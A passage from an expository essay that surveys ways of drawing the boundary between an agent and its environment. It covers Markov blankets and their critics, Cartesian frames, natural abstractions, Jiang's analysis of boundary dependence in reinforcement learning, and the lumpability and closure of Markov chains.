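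A defender could answer that the diagram is too crude, since the hammer acts on the neurons through the tendon and a sensory nerve. With the nerve in the diagram, the nerve replaces the hammer in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this reply and turn it into a further objection, that the blanket's position depends on how finely the modeller describes the causal chain. There is always a cause still closer to the brain, and they quote the philosopher Michael Anderson's remark that this line of thought ends at "the chemicals at the nearest synapse". The objection seems right to me only as far as it concerns the choice of diagram. — 

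Once the modeller has fixed the diagram, which variables screen off which is a matter of fact.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai criticised the mathematics in 2021. Bruineberg and colleagues report that this critique found inconsistent changes in Friston's treatment of blankets over the years, and found that the table of influences left the blanket's definition ambiguous. Friston and his co-authors accepted part of this and specified further conditions. In a commentary printed with Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl explain that the underlying difficulty is that a diagram of which parts influence which is not a Bayesian network. Even if an organism and its surroundings affect each other only through senses and muscles, their present states can both depend on earlier events that have left no trace in the present state of the senses and muscles.

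In their example, a friend gives you a phone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. Your memory and the paper now share the number, which is about 33 bits if all ten-digit numbers are equally likely. Nothing you currently see or do contains the number, so your present sensory and active states are not a blanket. Virgo and colleagues propose conditioning on the whole history of these states, which includes the moment when you read the number. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) likewise states the blanket condition for paths, meaning the courses variables take over a period, instead of for momentary states. This repairs the mathematics, but a record of everything that ever crossed a boundary is much harder to identify with a membrane.

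Other replies concern what a blanket is. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change randomly over time. Even if they are, someone still has to show that a blanket in the model corresponds to a border in the world. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts that the distinction is helpful but places the interpretations on a continuum. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) points out that a creature has to represent its own boundary to tell which events its actions caused, and concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is harsher than the original article and argues that Friston blankets would not serve their intended purpose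 even if everyone accepted the construct.

### A test on chemical spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the blanket condition on simulated objects with visible edges. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. At suitable settings, one of them forms spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die. Pearson traced the outline of each spot and compared the average concentration in its core with that in a ring just outside. Across about 96,000 observations, core and ring shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

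Conditioning on the flow of the chemicals across the outline raised the shared information to 0.130 nats, even though the flow looks like a natural blanket. Pearson attributes this to the flow's dependence on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, which makes it a collider, like the note about the two coins. Conditioning on the concentrations at the outline lowered the shared information only to 0.061 nats.

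Pearson then conditioned on both the flow and a band of the surrounding surface, and measured how much information the core shared with the region beyond the band. As a control, he repeated the measurement on disks of equal size that contained no spot. The typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels. The table gives the shared information in nats.

| Width of the band in pixels | Around spots | Around empty disks |
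|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| 8 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.032 | about 0 |
| 24 | about 0 | about 0 |

A band about as wide as the spot's radius screens the core from what lies beyond, but an even thinner band does the same for a patch of empty surface. Any field in which influence spreads by diffusion would give a similar result, so finding such a blanket is not evidence that it encloses an organism. Pearson acknowledges that the test was limited because it used averages instead of the full pattern, covered only single instants, and used a model without the random fluctuations that Friston assumes. The test does not show whether the history of a thin outline would screen the core better than the outline's present state does.

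### Persistence and causes

David Krakauer and colleagues' information theory of individuality defines an individual as a grouping that carries information from its past into its future, a different criterion from screening. Such a grouping need not have a skin or a cell wall. Let S be the present state of a candidate grouping, S′ its next state and E the present state of its environment. An analyst can measure the information that S shares with S′, or the information the two states share given E. The second measure discounts what the environment's state already reveals.

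Persistence alone is a weak standard, because a coin on a shelf scores well on both measures without doing anything. If we do not know which side is up, the side showing today gives one full bit of information about the side showing tomorrow, and taking the rest of the room into account does not reduce this.

The heated room also shows that a record of a system's behavior may not reveal which part carries a pattern forward. In the room's settled cycle, the temperature alternates between 19 and 20 degrees while the switch alternates between on and off. If the observer does not know where in the cycle the record begins, the present temperature gives one bit of information about the next. But the switch's position determines the present temperature, so once the observer knows that position, the present temperature adds no information about the next. The room therefore appears to carry the pattern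 forward under the first measure but not under the second. A longer record of the same cycle would not settle the question, because the temperature and switch never vary separately. Someone has to intervene to separate them, for example by taping the switch down.

Larissa Albantakis and colleagues use interventions to define a system's causal borders. Their definition relies on integrated information, a measure of how far a group of elements constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. A causal border encloses a group whose integrated information would fall if an element were added or removed.

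Once a boundary is in place, we can ask how much of an action comes from inside it. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, studied simulated creatures with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden units, each either on or off. The creatures evolved for 30,000 generations to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. For each movement, the researchers calculated which sensors and hidden units had caused it. At one step, a sensor with direct connections to both motors was not part of the cause, which the researchers could not have learned from the wiring diagram alone.

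Juel and colleagues built creatures that did the same task with either one sensor or two. Those with one sensor needed more memory, and hidden units accounted for a larger share of the direct causes of their movements. But when two-sensor creatures were given a harder task, the hidden units' direct contribution was weaker than in the easier task. The researchers could ask these questions only because they had built the creatures and knew which units were sensors. Their method can show how much passes through the boundary, but it does not find the boundary.

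### Dividing up choices

Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames in 2020 to describe agents without first deciding what their inputs and outputs are. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents the theory, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) restates part of it for philosophers. Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the agent's set of options, E is the environment's set of options, and · is a function that gives a world a · e in W for every a in A and e in E. If A and E are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

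Suppose someone chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The agent can ensure a fact if the fact holds in every world in at least one row, and can prevent it if the fact is false in every world in at least one row. It controls a fact if it can do both. A person choosing whether to take an umbrella controls whether they carry one. They can prevent getting wet by taking the umbrella, but they cannot ensure that they get wet, because the sun may shine.

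If the person can look outside first, the table gains two rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if it rains | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

Now the person also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant treats neither pair of rows as more basic. One could take the first two rows as the actions and the other two as policies built from them, or start from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" and build the first two from those.

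In this theory, having the extra rows is what it means for the agent to observe the rain. An agent can observe whether a fact holds if, for any two of its options, it has a third that gives the same world as the first wherever the fact holds and the same world as the second wherever it does not. The first table fails this test for rain because it has no row for "umbrella if it rains, none otherwise". The second table passes because its extra rows supply the missing options.

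It follows that no agent can observe a fact that it controls, provided the environment has at least one option. To observe, in this sense, whether they carry an umbrella, the person would need an option that leaves the umbrella at home in exactly the worlds where they carry it. By the same definition, a bystander with only one option observes everything, because it has no two different options to combine. If we add a column for a meteor that destroys the earth before the person is born, the person no longer controls whether they carry an umbrella, since in that column there is nobody to carry it. They can still ensure that they carry one if no meteor strikes.

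### Coarser worlds and larger agents

Coarsening the worlds changes the table without changing anyone's options. Garrabrant and colleagues use a function p that sends each detailed world to a coarser one, and replace every entry a · e with p(a · e). Some facts drop out of the description, but an agent can ensure a remaining fact exactly when it could ensure the corresponding set of detailed worlds.

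Suppose the coarse worlds record only whether the person gets wet. "Umbrella" and "umbrella only if it rains" then produce identical rows, dry in both kinds of weather. The other two options also produce identical rows, wet in the rain and dry in the sun. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, so at this level a person who can see the weather is equivalent to one who cannot. Looking outside only spares the person from carrying an umbrella in the sun, and the coarse worlds don't record whether the person carries one.

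Coarsening can even create an observation. If the coarse worlds record only the weather, both rows of the first table become "rain, sun". The person who could not see the rain now meets the definition of observing it, because the description no longer distinguishes between their options. An analyst who finds that an agent observes something should therefore check whether the agent still has any choices to base on it.

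A frame can also treat several people as one agent. In tennis doubles, suppose that each partner covers the left or right half of the court and that the ball lands on the left or the right. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. In the team's frame, the agent has four options, one for each pair of positions, and the environment has two. In one player's frame, the agent has two options and the environment has four, because the partner is now part of the environment. Both frames contain the same eight worlds.

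The team controls whether the partners cover both halves of the court, but a single player does not, because her partner may go to either half whatever she does. If she can watch her partner move first, she can take the other half and ensure on her own that they cover both. Blaming her for an open half therefore assumes that she could see where her partner went, whereas blaming the team does not require that assumption.

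Garrabrant and colleagues describe a company's sales department as a subagent of the company. Similarly, a person who has made a commitment is a subagent of that same person before the commitment, when they had more options.

### Dividing objects and dividing states

Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames*, partly a response to the AI researcher Andrew Critch's work on boundaries, distinguishes dividing a collection of objects from dividing the ways the world can be. In a world of two lamps, each on or off, an analyst can partition the objects by putting the first lamp inside the system and the second outside. This also factors the world's four possible states into two independent parts, one for the state of each lamp.

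The same four states can also be factorised into whether the first lamp is on and whether the lamps match. These two factors vary freely and together determine the state of both lamps, but whether the lamps match is not the state of either lamp. Every partition of the objects gives a factorisation of the states, but some factorisations, like this one, do not come from any partition.

Garrabrant considers the more general notion, factoring the states, necessary for things such as genes, memes and algorithms. An algorithm may run on several computers at once, or another program may predict what it will do, so a list of the atoms inside it would not capture what it is. Someone who wants to know where an organism ends can at least start from a list of its cells, but factoring the states allows far more divisions, and choosing one requires a reason to prefer it.

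These divisions have sharp edges, but Garrabrant also describes a thick boundary, where the inside and the outside overlap. Suppose three lamps stand in a row, each either on or off. Let the inside be the first and second lamps and the outside be the second and third. Each side has four states, but only 8 of the 16 pairs are possible, because both sides include the middle lamp, which can't be on and off at once. Once we know the middle lamp's state, any state of the first lamp is compatible with any state of the third. The middle lamp screens one side from the other as a Markov blanket does, except that this screening depends on which states are possible together, not on their probabilities. Garrabrant adds that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary, which resembles the repair that Virgo and colleagues proposed for the phone number.

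Critch replied in the comments that he also wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries, which are often easier to express as Markov blankets between abstract variables than as divisions between particles. He suggested "part" for a division of objects and "factor" for a division of states. Garrabrant agreed that "boundary" should cover both.

### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, argues that the division between agent and environment exists only in a zoomed-out description. The fully detailed description contains only interacting matter. Noise wipes out most of that detail over long distances, so only a summary of it is relevant to things far away. For example, given the total mass, momentum and centre of mass of each of two distant stars, the motion of the plasma in one is almost independent of the motion in the other.

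For example, suppose the earlier bit is copied repeatedly, each time from the previous copy and with 90% accuracy. The first copy shares 0.53 bits with the original, the second 0.32 and the tenth less than 0.01. Now suppose the same bit starts in 1,001 places and each instance is copied ten times in succession, independently of the others. Each final copy is right only about 55% of the time, but the majority value is right more than 99.9% of the time. A feature that many details share can therefore survive over distances at which a detail stored in one place is lost.

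Wentworth defines a system's output as whatever information about it still matters far away, and its input as whatever information about distant things still matters to it. When a laptop runs a short program that calculates 5 × 12 + 3, the user sees 63 on the screen but not the voltages in the transistors. If someone across the room could work out those voltages, perhaps from radio emissions, programmers would say that the abstraction leaks.

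This offers an answer to the problem of the nearest synapse. The eye, photoreceptors and optic nerve all carry much the same information about distant things, so moving the boundary from one to another hardly changes the summary, and the analyst does not need to find the last cause before the brain. But the input is then a fact about the environment, which the data reaching the agent may represent poorly. The agent can therefore be uncertain about its own inputs, which is odd if "input" means what the agent receives.

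The proposal also depends on what counts as far away. To a user at the keyboard, the laptop's power consumption is a detail lost in noise, but an engineer with a meter on the power cable can measure it and may be able to infer what the program is doing. The two therefore have different summaries of the same laptop and would list different outputs for it.

### What each method needs from the analyst

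An advantage of statistical screening is that an analyst can test for it in a record without first deciding who or what makes choices. Pearson could reject the outline of a spot as a blanket because the data could have come out otherwise. But the test requires variables that vary separately. In the heated room's settled cycle, the temperature determines the switch and the switch determines the temperature, so either one screens off everything else in the record. Every boundary therefore passes, and the test can't help the analyst choose between them.

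Cartesian frames need no record or probabilities, and the same definitions apply to teams and coarser descriptions. But they do require a list of options, which the theory does not supply. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually stipulates this list. The thermostat, as the electrician installed it, has only one rule, so its table has one row and it controls nothing. If we also allow the crossed wiring, the table has two rows, and the thermostat controls whether the heater comes on below 20 degrees. We cannot determine from the table whether crossed wiring is an option for the thermostat or only for the electrician.

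Frames are also symmetrical, so swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains. Deciding which side, if either, should be called an agent requires further assumptions about goals and adaptation.

Interventions can provide much of what both methods lack. Suppose an analyst disconnects the heated room's switch from the thermostat and sets it at random. The temperature and the switch's setting now vary separately, so the screening test becomes informative, and each setting shows the effect of one option. If the room's temperature no longer depends on the thermostat's internal workings, the switch carried all of the thermostat's influence on the room, and the analyst can draw the boundary there. If some dependence remains, perhaps because the thermostat's electronics warm the air slightly, the list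 of outputs is missing a variable.

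## What changes when the boundary moves

An analyst can often defend several boundaries for the same apparatus, so it matters which conclusions would still hold with a different boundary. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Nan Jiang (2019) studied this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He kept the learning program and its data fixed, moved the boundary between agent and environment, and checked which quantities in the theory changed.

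Most of that theory concerns value functions. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. If the agent follows a fixed policy and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of the next three steps, the value of state s is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where E is the average over anything random and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the heated room, let the reward for a step be minus the distance from 20 degrees at the end of that step, and let γ be 0.9. From 20 degrees the thermostat produces the readings 19, 20, 19, 20, so the rewards are −1, 0, −1, 0 and the value is −1/(1 − 0.81), or about −5.3. The value of 19 degrees is 0.9 times that, about −4.7. The room is worth more at 19 than at its target of 20, because value counts only what comes next.

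The optimal value function, Q*(s, a), gives the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterwards. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state, which is why many learning programs try to estimate it.

### One game, two optimal value functions

Jiang opens with a program that learns to play Atari games. The game produces a high-resolution screen, a pre-processing step shrinks it, and a neural network estimates Q* from the small image. The state is the small image if the shrinking step counts as part of the environment, and the full screen if it counts as part of the agent.

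Two full screens might differ only in a single pixel, a missile about to hit the player, which the shrinking step removes. Q* can have different values for the two screens if the full screen is the state, but if the small image is the state, it has a single value that averages over both. Earlier images might help distinguish the two situations, and Jiang allows for this by treating the whole history of images and actions as the state. But a full screen can still contain something that no history of small images reveals.

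The program makes the same moves and gets the same score under either description, but the claim "the program has learned Q*" may be true under only one of them.

### A guarantee that moves with the boundary

Jiang's smallest example has one step and one action. The context is A or B with equal probability, and the action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's only candidate estimate is 0.5 in both contexts.

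Suppose a learner estimates the reward as 0.5 in two equally likely contexts, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. If we treat them as a single context, the expected reward is 0.5 and the estimate is exactly right. If we treat them as separate, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 each time. Realizability, the common theoretical assumption that the true value function is among the learner's candidates, therefore holds only when we merge the contexts. The learning algorithm works identically in both cases, because it only compares 0.5 with a reward of 1 or 0.

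A more tolerant version of the theory allows for imperfect candidates. Its guarantee is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′)),

where v is the average reward that the learned policy earns and v* is the best achievable average. C measures how well the data cover the actions, and is 1 here because there is only one. The error in fitting the data is ε, which we can set to 0. The remaining term, ε′, is the mean squared gap between the best candidate and the truth.

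With the contexts merged, ε′ is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With the contexts separate, ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5, which is worthless because rewards are never negative.

Both guarantees are true, since the policy earns 0.5 on average wherever the analyst draws the boundary. The boundary affects only how much the analyst can prove. The analyst can calculate the guarantee at several boundaries and keep the highest, but Jiang points out that there may be other boundaries nobody has thought of.

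### What survives the move

The optimal policy can also change, as in this card game. A player picks one of two decks, draws a card and calls "red" or "black", winning 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise. The first deck is 90% red and the second is 50% red. The player wears a blindfold, which we can count as part of the player or part of the world. If it is part of the player, the state includes the card's colour, even though the colour never affects the call.

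| Quantity | Blindfold in the player | Blindfold in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | either deck, then call the colour shown | first deck, then "red" |
| Optimal value | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value of calling "red" after drawing from the first deck | 1 for a red card, 0 for a black one | 0.9 |
| Mean squared Bellman error of estimating that value as 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Expected return of "first deck, then 'red'" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

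The Bellman error is the gap between an estimated value and the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Many algorithms are designed to make it small. The card game ends with the call, so the error here is just the gap between the estimate and the expected reward. If the state includes the card, an estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.1 for red cards and by 0.9 for black ones, so the mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

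According to Jiang, value functions, the optimal policy, the optimal value and the Bellman error depend on the boundary. A fixed policy's expected return from the starting distribution does not depend on the boundary. Anyone can estimate that return by averaging the results of many games, without deciding where the player ends. After 10,000 games of "first deck, then 'red'", the average will usually be within 0.006 of the expected return, 0.9.

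The words "from the starting distribution" are essential, because the return from "a red card has just come off the first deck" is a different kind of quantity. When the blindfold is part of the world, that state does not exist.

The policy "first deck, then 'red'" achieves 100% of the optimum under one boundary and 90% under the other, so a researcher who reports a percentage of the optimum has to state the boundary, while one who reports the average score does not. The same test works outside reinforcement learning. In the heated room, the average temperature over the settled cycle is 19.5 degrees wherever the analyst draws the boundary, but whether the system has memory depends on that choice.

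### What ordinary data can verify

The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives examples in which even unlimited data do not determine the Bellman error of a single estimate. Jiang finds this unsurprising, because moving the boundary changes the Bellman error but not the data.

An experimenter who can return to the same state and sample again can use a known method to estimate the squared Bellman error. In the example with contexts A and B, the experimenter gets two rewards, r and r′, and averages the product (0.5 − r)(0.5 − r′). If the experimenter restores the exact context, the two rewards are equal and the product is always 0.25, which is the error for the separate contexts. If the experimenter starts the game afresh, the rewards are independent, the product is 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, and the average is 0, which is the error for the merged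 contexts. The experimenter therefore chooses a boundary when deciding what counts as "the same state".

Jiang also proves (Proposition 10) that no algorithm can reliably check realizability from ordinary data. The proof compares two worlds with a very large number of contexts. In one, a new toss of a fair coin determines each reward. In the other, a single toss fixes each context's reward in advance, so that context always gives the same reward. The constant estimate 0.5 is the true value function in the first world but is far from it in the second. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) attributes the list of boundary-dependent quantities to this proposition, but Jiang gives that list separately.

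As long as no context occurs twice, both worlds produce a sequence that looks like fair coin tosses, and no test can distinguish them better than chance. With a billion equally likely contexts and 1,000 observations, the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 2,000. An experimenter who could return to a context several times would soon learn which world it was.

### Experts who see more than their pupils

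In imitation learning, a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. Jiang shows that the demonstrations can be useless if the learner's boundary loses information that the expert has.

An expert who plays the card game without a blindfold wins every time from either deck, so always drawing from the second deck is an optimal policy. If a blindfolded learner copies that policy, it wins only half the time, whatever it calls. The learner could have won 90% of the time with the first deck, but the expert never drew from it in the demonstrations.

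Researchers already knew that copying actions can fail when the learner cannot reproduce the expert's policy, so some methods consider the return that followed each action. That does not help here because every demonstration earned a return of 1, so the returns don't favor either deck.

The expert's demonstrations are useless only in the worst case. If the expert used both decks, it would call "red" 90% of the time with the first and 50% with the second. A learner who knew that the expert could see the cards could then work out which deck to choose, but only by treating the demonstrations as evidence about the decks instead of as a policy to copy.

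A similar mismatch can arise when researchers train a network to imitate a planning program, as Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues did with Atari games in 2014. The planner tries many continuations from the current position, so it has to restore that position each time. Programmers often do this by copying the simulator's entire memory because it is convenient, but the copy can include the state of the pseudorandom number generator, which produces the game's apparently random events. Every continuation then contains the same "random" events, so the planner can choose actions that suit them, which the network can't do because its only input is the screen.

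### The boundary at which chance disappears

Jiang calls this extreme choice "boundary 0". Any random change of state can be written as

s′ = T(s, a, σ),

where T is a fixed function and σ is a random number. If we generate all the values of σ before the start and include them in the state, the starting state is random but everything after it is deterministic. In the card game, σ is the order of the shuffled decks. In a computer simulation, the pseudorandom generator plays this part.

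Randomness causes many of the difficulties in reinforcement learning, and there are reliable algorithms for deterministic worlds. If every world is deterministic at some boundary, why not always draw the boundary there and use those algorithms?

A small game shows why. From the opening position, chance leads with equal probability to a winning position, which pays 1, or to a losing position, which pays 0. With no discounting, the true values of the opening, winning and losing positions are 0.5, 1 and 0. Call the estimates v, w and l. An algorithm for deterministic worlds tries to match each estimate to whatever follows, so it minimises

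½[(v − w)² + (w − 1)²] + ½[(v − l)² + l²].

The minimum is at v = 0.5, w = 0.75 and l = 0.25, so the values of both later positions are wrong even with unlimited data. At boundary 0 there are two opening positions, one that always leads to the win and one that always leads to the loss. An estimator that could distinguish them would get every value right. Jiang explains that the algorithm's target is the values of a player who foresees every chance event, and the actual estimator lacks the information to represent those values.

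### Conclusions that hold at every boundary

According to Jiang, an analysis is boundary-invariant if its assumptions and its definition of the optimal value refer to states and actions only through the numbers that the candidate estimates assign to them, averaged over naturally generated data. Each candidate assigns the same number to a given data point wherever the boundary lies, so these averages do not change when the boundary moves.

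Both restrictions in the condition are necessary. If the analyst could use any function, they could choose one equal to 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, and averaging with it would recover facts about that state. Averaging over data concentrated on one state would do the same. Jiang concedes that his condition is not perfectly rigorous and offers it as a guideline.

For one-step problems like the one with contexts A and B, he replaces realizability with two weaker requirements. First, some candidate must match the average reward under every policy that the candidates recommend. Second, squared error must identify that candidate: any other candidate's squared error must be larger by exactly the mean squared distance between the two. The estimate 0.5 meets both requirements, and the resulting guarantee is 0.5 whether the contexts are separate or merged.

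Being right on average is not enough for the algorithm to pick a candidate. Suppose both contexts yield 0.5, and one candidate assigns them the values 1 and 0 while the other assigns 0.6 to both. The first is right on average, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second. The algorithm therefore picks the second, although it is wrong on average.

Jiang extends the approach to Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm that estimates long-run values by repeatedly fitting them to the reward plus the previous estimate of what follows. The proofs are harder than the usual ones, which can rely on equations that hold in every state. Checking the new requirements takes a lot of work because they cover every candidate and every distribution of data that the candidates' policies could produce.

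The analyst also can no longer make statements about individual states. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the policy of a valid candidate, not with the best conceivable policy. For the blindfolded card player, the benchmark is 0.9, and the analysis leaves out the 1 that a sighted player could win.

A player deciding whether to pay to have the blindfold removed needs that missing number, the difference between the optimal values at the two boundaries, which is 0.1 per game. Jiang has a different reason for not insisting on invariance everywhere, which is that boundary-dependent analyses make stronger assumptions and are therefore mathematically easier. He wanted to show that invariant analysis is feasible and to add concrete mathematics to a conceptual discussion.

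### Rules for placing the boundary

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the boundary between agent and environment at "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A Rubik's cube is part of the environment even for an agent that knows exactly how it works, and that agent may still be unable to solve it. Under this rule the boundary usually lies inside the agent's body, so a robot's motors and sensors normally count as part of the environment.

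Sutton and Barto always place the calculation of rewards outside the agent, even if it physically happens inside the machine. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They accept that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, since a complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary.

The rule settles some of the cases above. A player who cannot remove the blindfold has to count it as part of the world, so the relevant optimum is 0.9. If the player can take it off, doing so is one of the available actions. The Atari program's shrinking step belongs to the environment if learning cannot alter it.

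The rule works less well inside a neural network. An analyst could draw the agent's boundary around all the layers or only the last few. If a programmer freezes the early layers, so that training no longer changes them, they are outside the learner's control and the boundary moves inwards, even though freezing them does not itself change the network's output for any image. The rule also assumes we already have a list of what the agent can choose, as Cartesian frames do. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can itself change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

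According to Abel and colleagues, Anna Harutyunyan of Google DeepMind notes in an unpublished essay, *What is an agent?* (2020), that the boundary around a person holding a stick can plausibly include or exclude the stick. The example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who observed that the stick can belong to the person's means of acting and observing, depending on the activity. Someone who grips the stick to feel their way through a dark room notices the furniture at its tip, while someone who holds it loosely to judge its weight notices the stick itself. The person's control over the stick may be much the same in both cases, so the activity helps to place the boundary when Sutton and Barto's rule does not settle it.

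*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Harutyunyan's essay on a related gap. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. They have no equally standard model of an agent, and a particular learning algorithm does not replace one.

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) cites both Jiang and the essay for the freedom to choose a boundary. It places the boundary within the formula that many programs use to estimate value, a sum of features multiplied by weights. The features describe how the environment appears and count as outside, while the weights express what the agent values and count as inside. This still leaves a choice, because "features" can mean anything from the raw observation to a state the agent has constructed.

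Harutyunyan and colleagues also question whether a strict separation between agent and environment is useful. Their main example comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the coupling between agent and environment is the same whether the address is in a notebook or in memory. They propose using complex numbers to measure how well the two sides fit together, but they present this as a conceptual sketch and have not yet developed algorithms from it.

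Jiang's results partly support this view. If Otto's habits stay fixed, his chance of reaching the museum is the same whether the notebook counts as part of him or as part of his surroundings. But what he has to learn changes. Opening the notebook is an action when it counts as part of his surroundings, so he has to learn when to do it. If the notebook counts as part of him, he already has the address and only has to learn the route.

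## When a coarser description still predicts correctly

A coarse description can meet Floridi and Sanders' consistency condition and still predict badly, as the heated room's yes-or-no band does. Coarse-graining merges many states of a fine description into one state of a coarser one. To predict from the coarser description, an analyst has to check that the merged states have the same future in that description. If the analyst also wants to act on the system, they have to check that it makes no difference which of the merged states the action produces.

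### Merging the states of a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, a system moves at random from state to state, and the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Here is one with three states.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose an analyst merges states 2 and 3 into a single state M. The two states behave differently, since the chain can go to state 2 in one step from state 2 but not from state 3. However, both lead to state 1 with probability 0.4, and therefore to M with probability 0.6, so the coarse description is itself a Markov chain. It goes from 1 to M with probability 0.5 and from M to 1 with probability 0.4.

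The mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell proved exactly when this works. Divide the states into blocks, and write P(x → B) for the total probability of going from state x to any state in block B. The chain is lumpable with respect to those blocks if and only if

P(x → B) = P(y → B)

for every two states x and y in the same block and every block B. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates the theorem with Kemeny and Snell's weather in the Land of Oz, where rain and snow can merge into "bad weather" because a nice day is equally likely to follow either.

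If row 3 is changed to (0.1, 0, 0.9), the present coarse state is no longer enough for the best prediction, because it also helps to know how long the chain has been in M. When the chain leaves state 1, it goes to state 2 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and to state 3 with probability 0.4, so the chance that it returns at the next step is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. If it spends a second step in M, it is probably in state 3 by then, and the chance of returning falls to 0.125. After a third step the chance is 0.103, and it continues to fall towards 0.1.

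An analyst who overlooked this and fitted a two-state chain to a long record would estimate the chance of returning to state 1 as 0.125, the long-run average. The fitted chain would correctly put the system in state 1 for 20% of the time, but just after the system left state 1, it would underestimate the chance of an immediate return by more than half. Agreement with long-run averages is therefore weak evidence that a coarse description predicts well.

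*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) measures the failure in bits, as how much more uncertain the next coarse state is to someone who knows only the present coarse state than to someone who knows the present fine state. In the altered chain the difference is about 0.026 bits per step. An analyst can reduce it by using several recent coarse states. No fixed number of past states makes the prediction exact, because a long run of M's could have started at any earlier time, but after three M's in a row the chance of returning is always between 0.1 and 0.103.

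Most ways of merging states destroy the Markov property, and an analyst can't try them all, because there are 115,975 ways to divide 10 states into blocks and about 50 trillion ways to divide 20. In *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007) instead look for eigenvectors, lists of numbers that the transition matrix only rescales. For the original chain, the matrix turns (5, −4, −4) into (0.5, −0.4, −0.4), and the equal entries for states 2 and 3 show that these states can merge. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup also note that one chain can have several valid lumpings, so a coarse description that passes the test may not be the only correct one.

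### How large a model the coarse record needs

Kemeny and Snell's test applies when the probabilities of the next state in the fine description depend only on the current state. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends the test to processes in which earlier events also matter. It groups all past histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group is a "causal state". The causal states and the transitions between them form the process's ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts as well as the whole history.

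A coarse description is computationally closed if its causal states are a coarse-graining of the fine description's causal states. An analyst can then coarse-grain a model of the fine record or build a model directly from the coarse record, and the two models will agree. They agree for the original three-state chain because the coarse record has two causal states, 1 and M, and M merges 2 and 3.

They do not agree in the altered chain. Its fine description has three causal states. The coarse record contains less detail, but its best model is larger, with infinitely many causal states. There is one for each number of steps since the chain last left state 1, because each number gives a different chance of returning. The chain can be in state 3 after any number of steps, so merging the three fine causal states cannot produce the coarse ones.

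Rosas and colleagues also define two other kinds of closure. A coarse description is informationally closed if adding the fine history to the coarse history does not improve predictions of the coarse future. It is causally closed if every distinction in the fine history that affects the coarse future is visible in the coarse history. They prove that these two conditions are equivalent and that both imply computational closure when the coarse state is a function of the present fine state.

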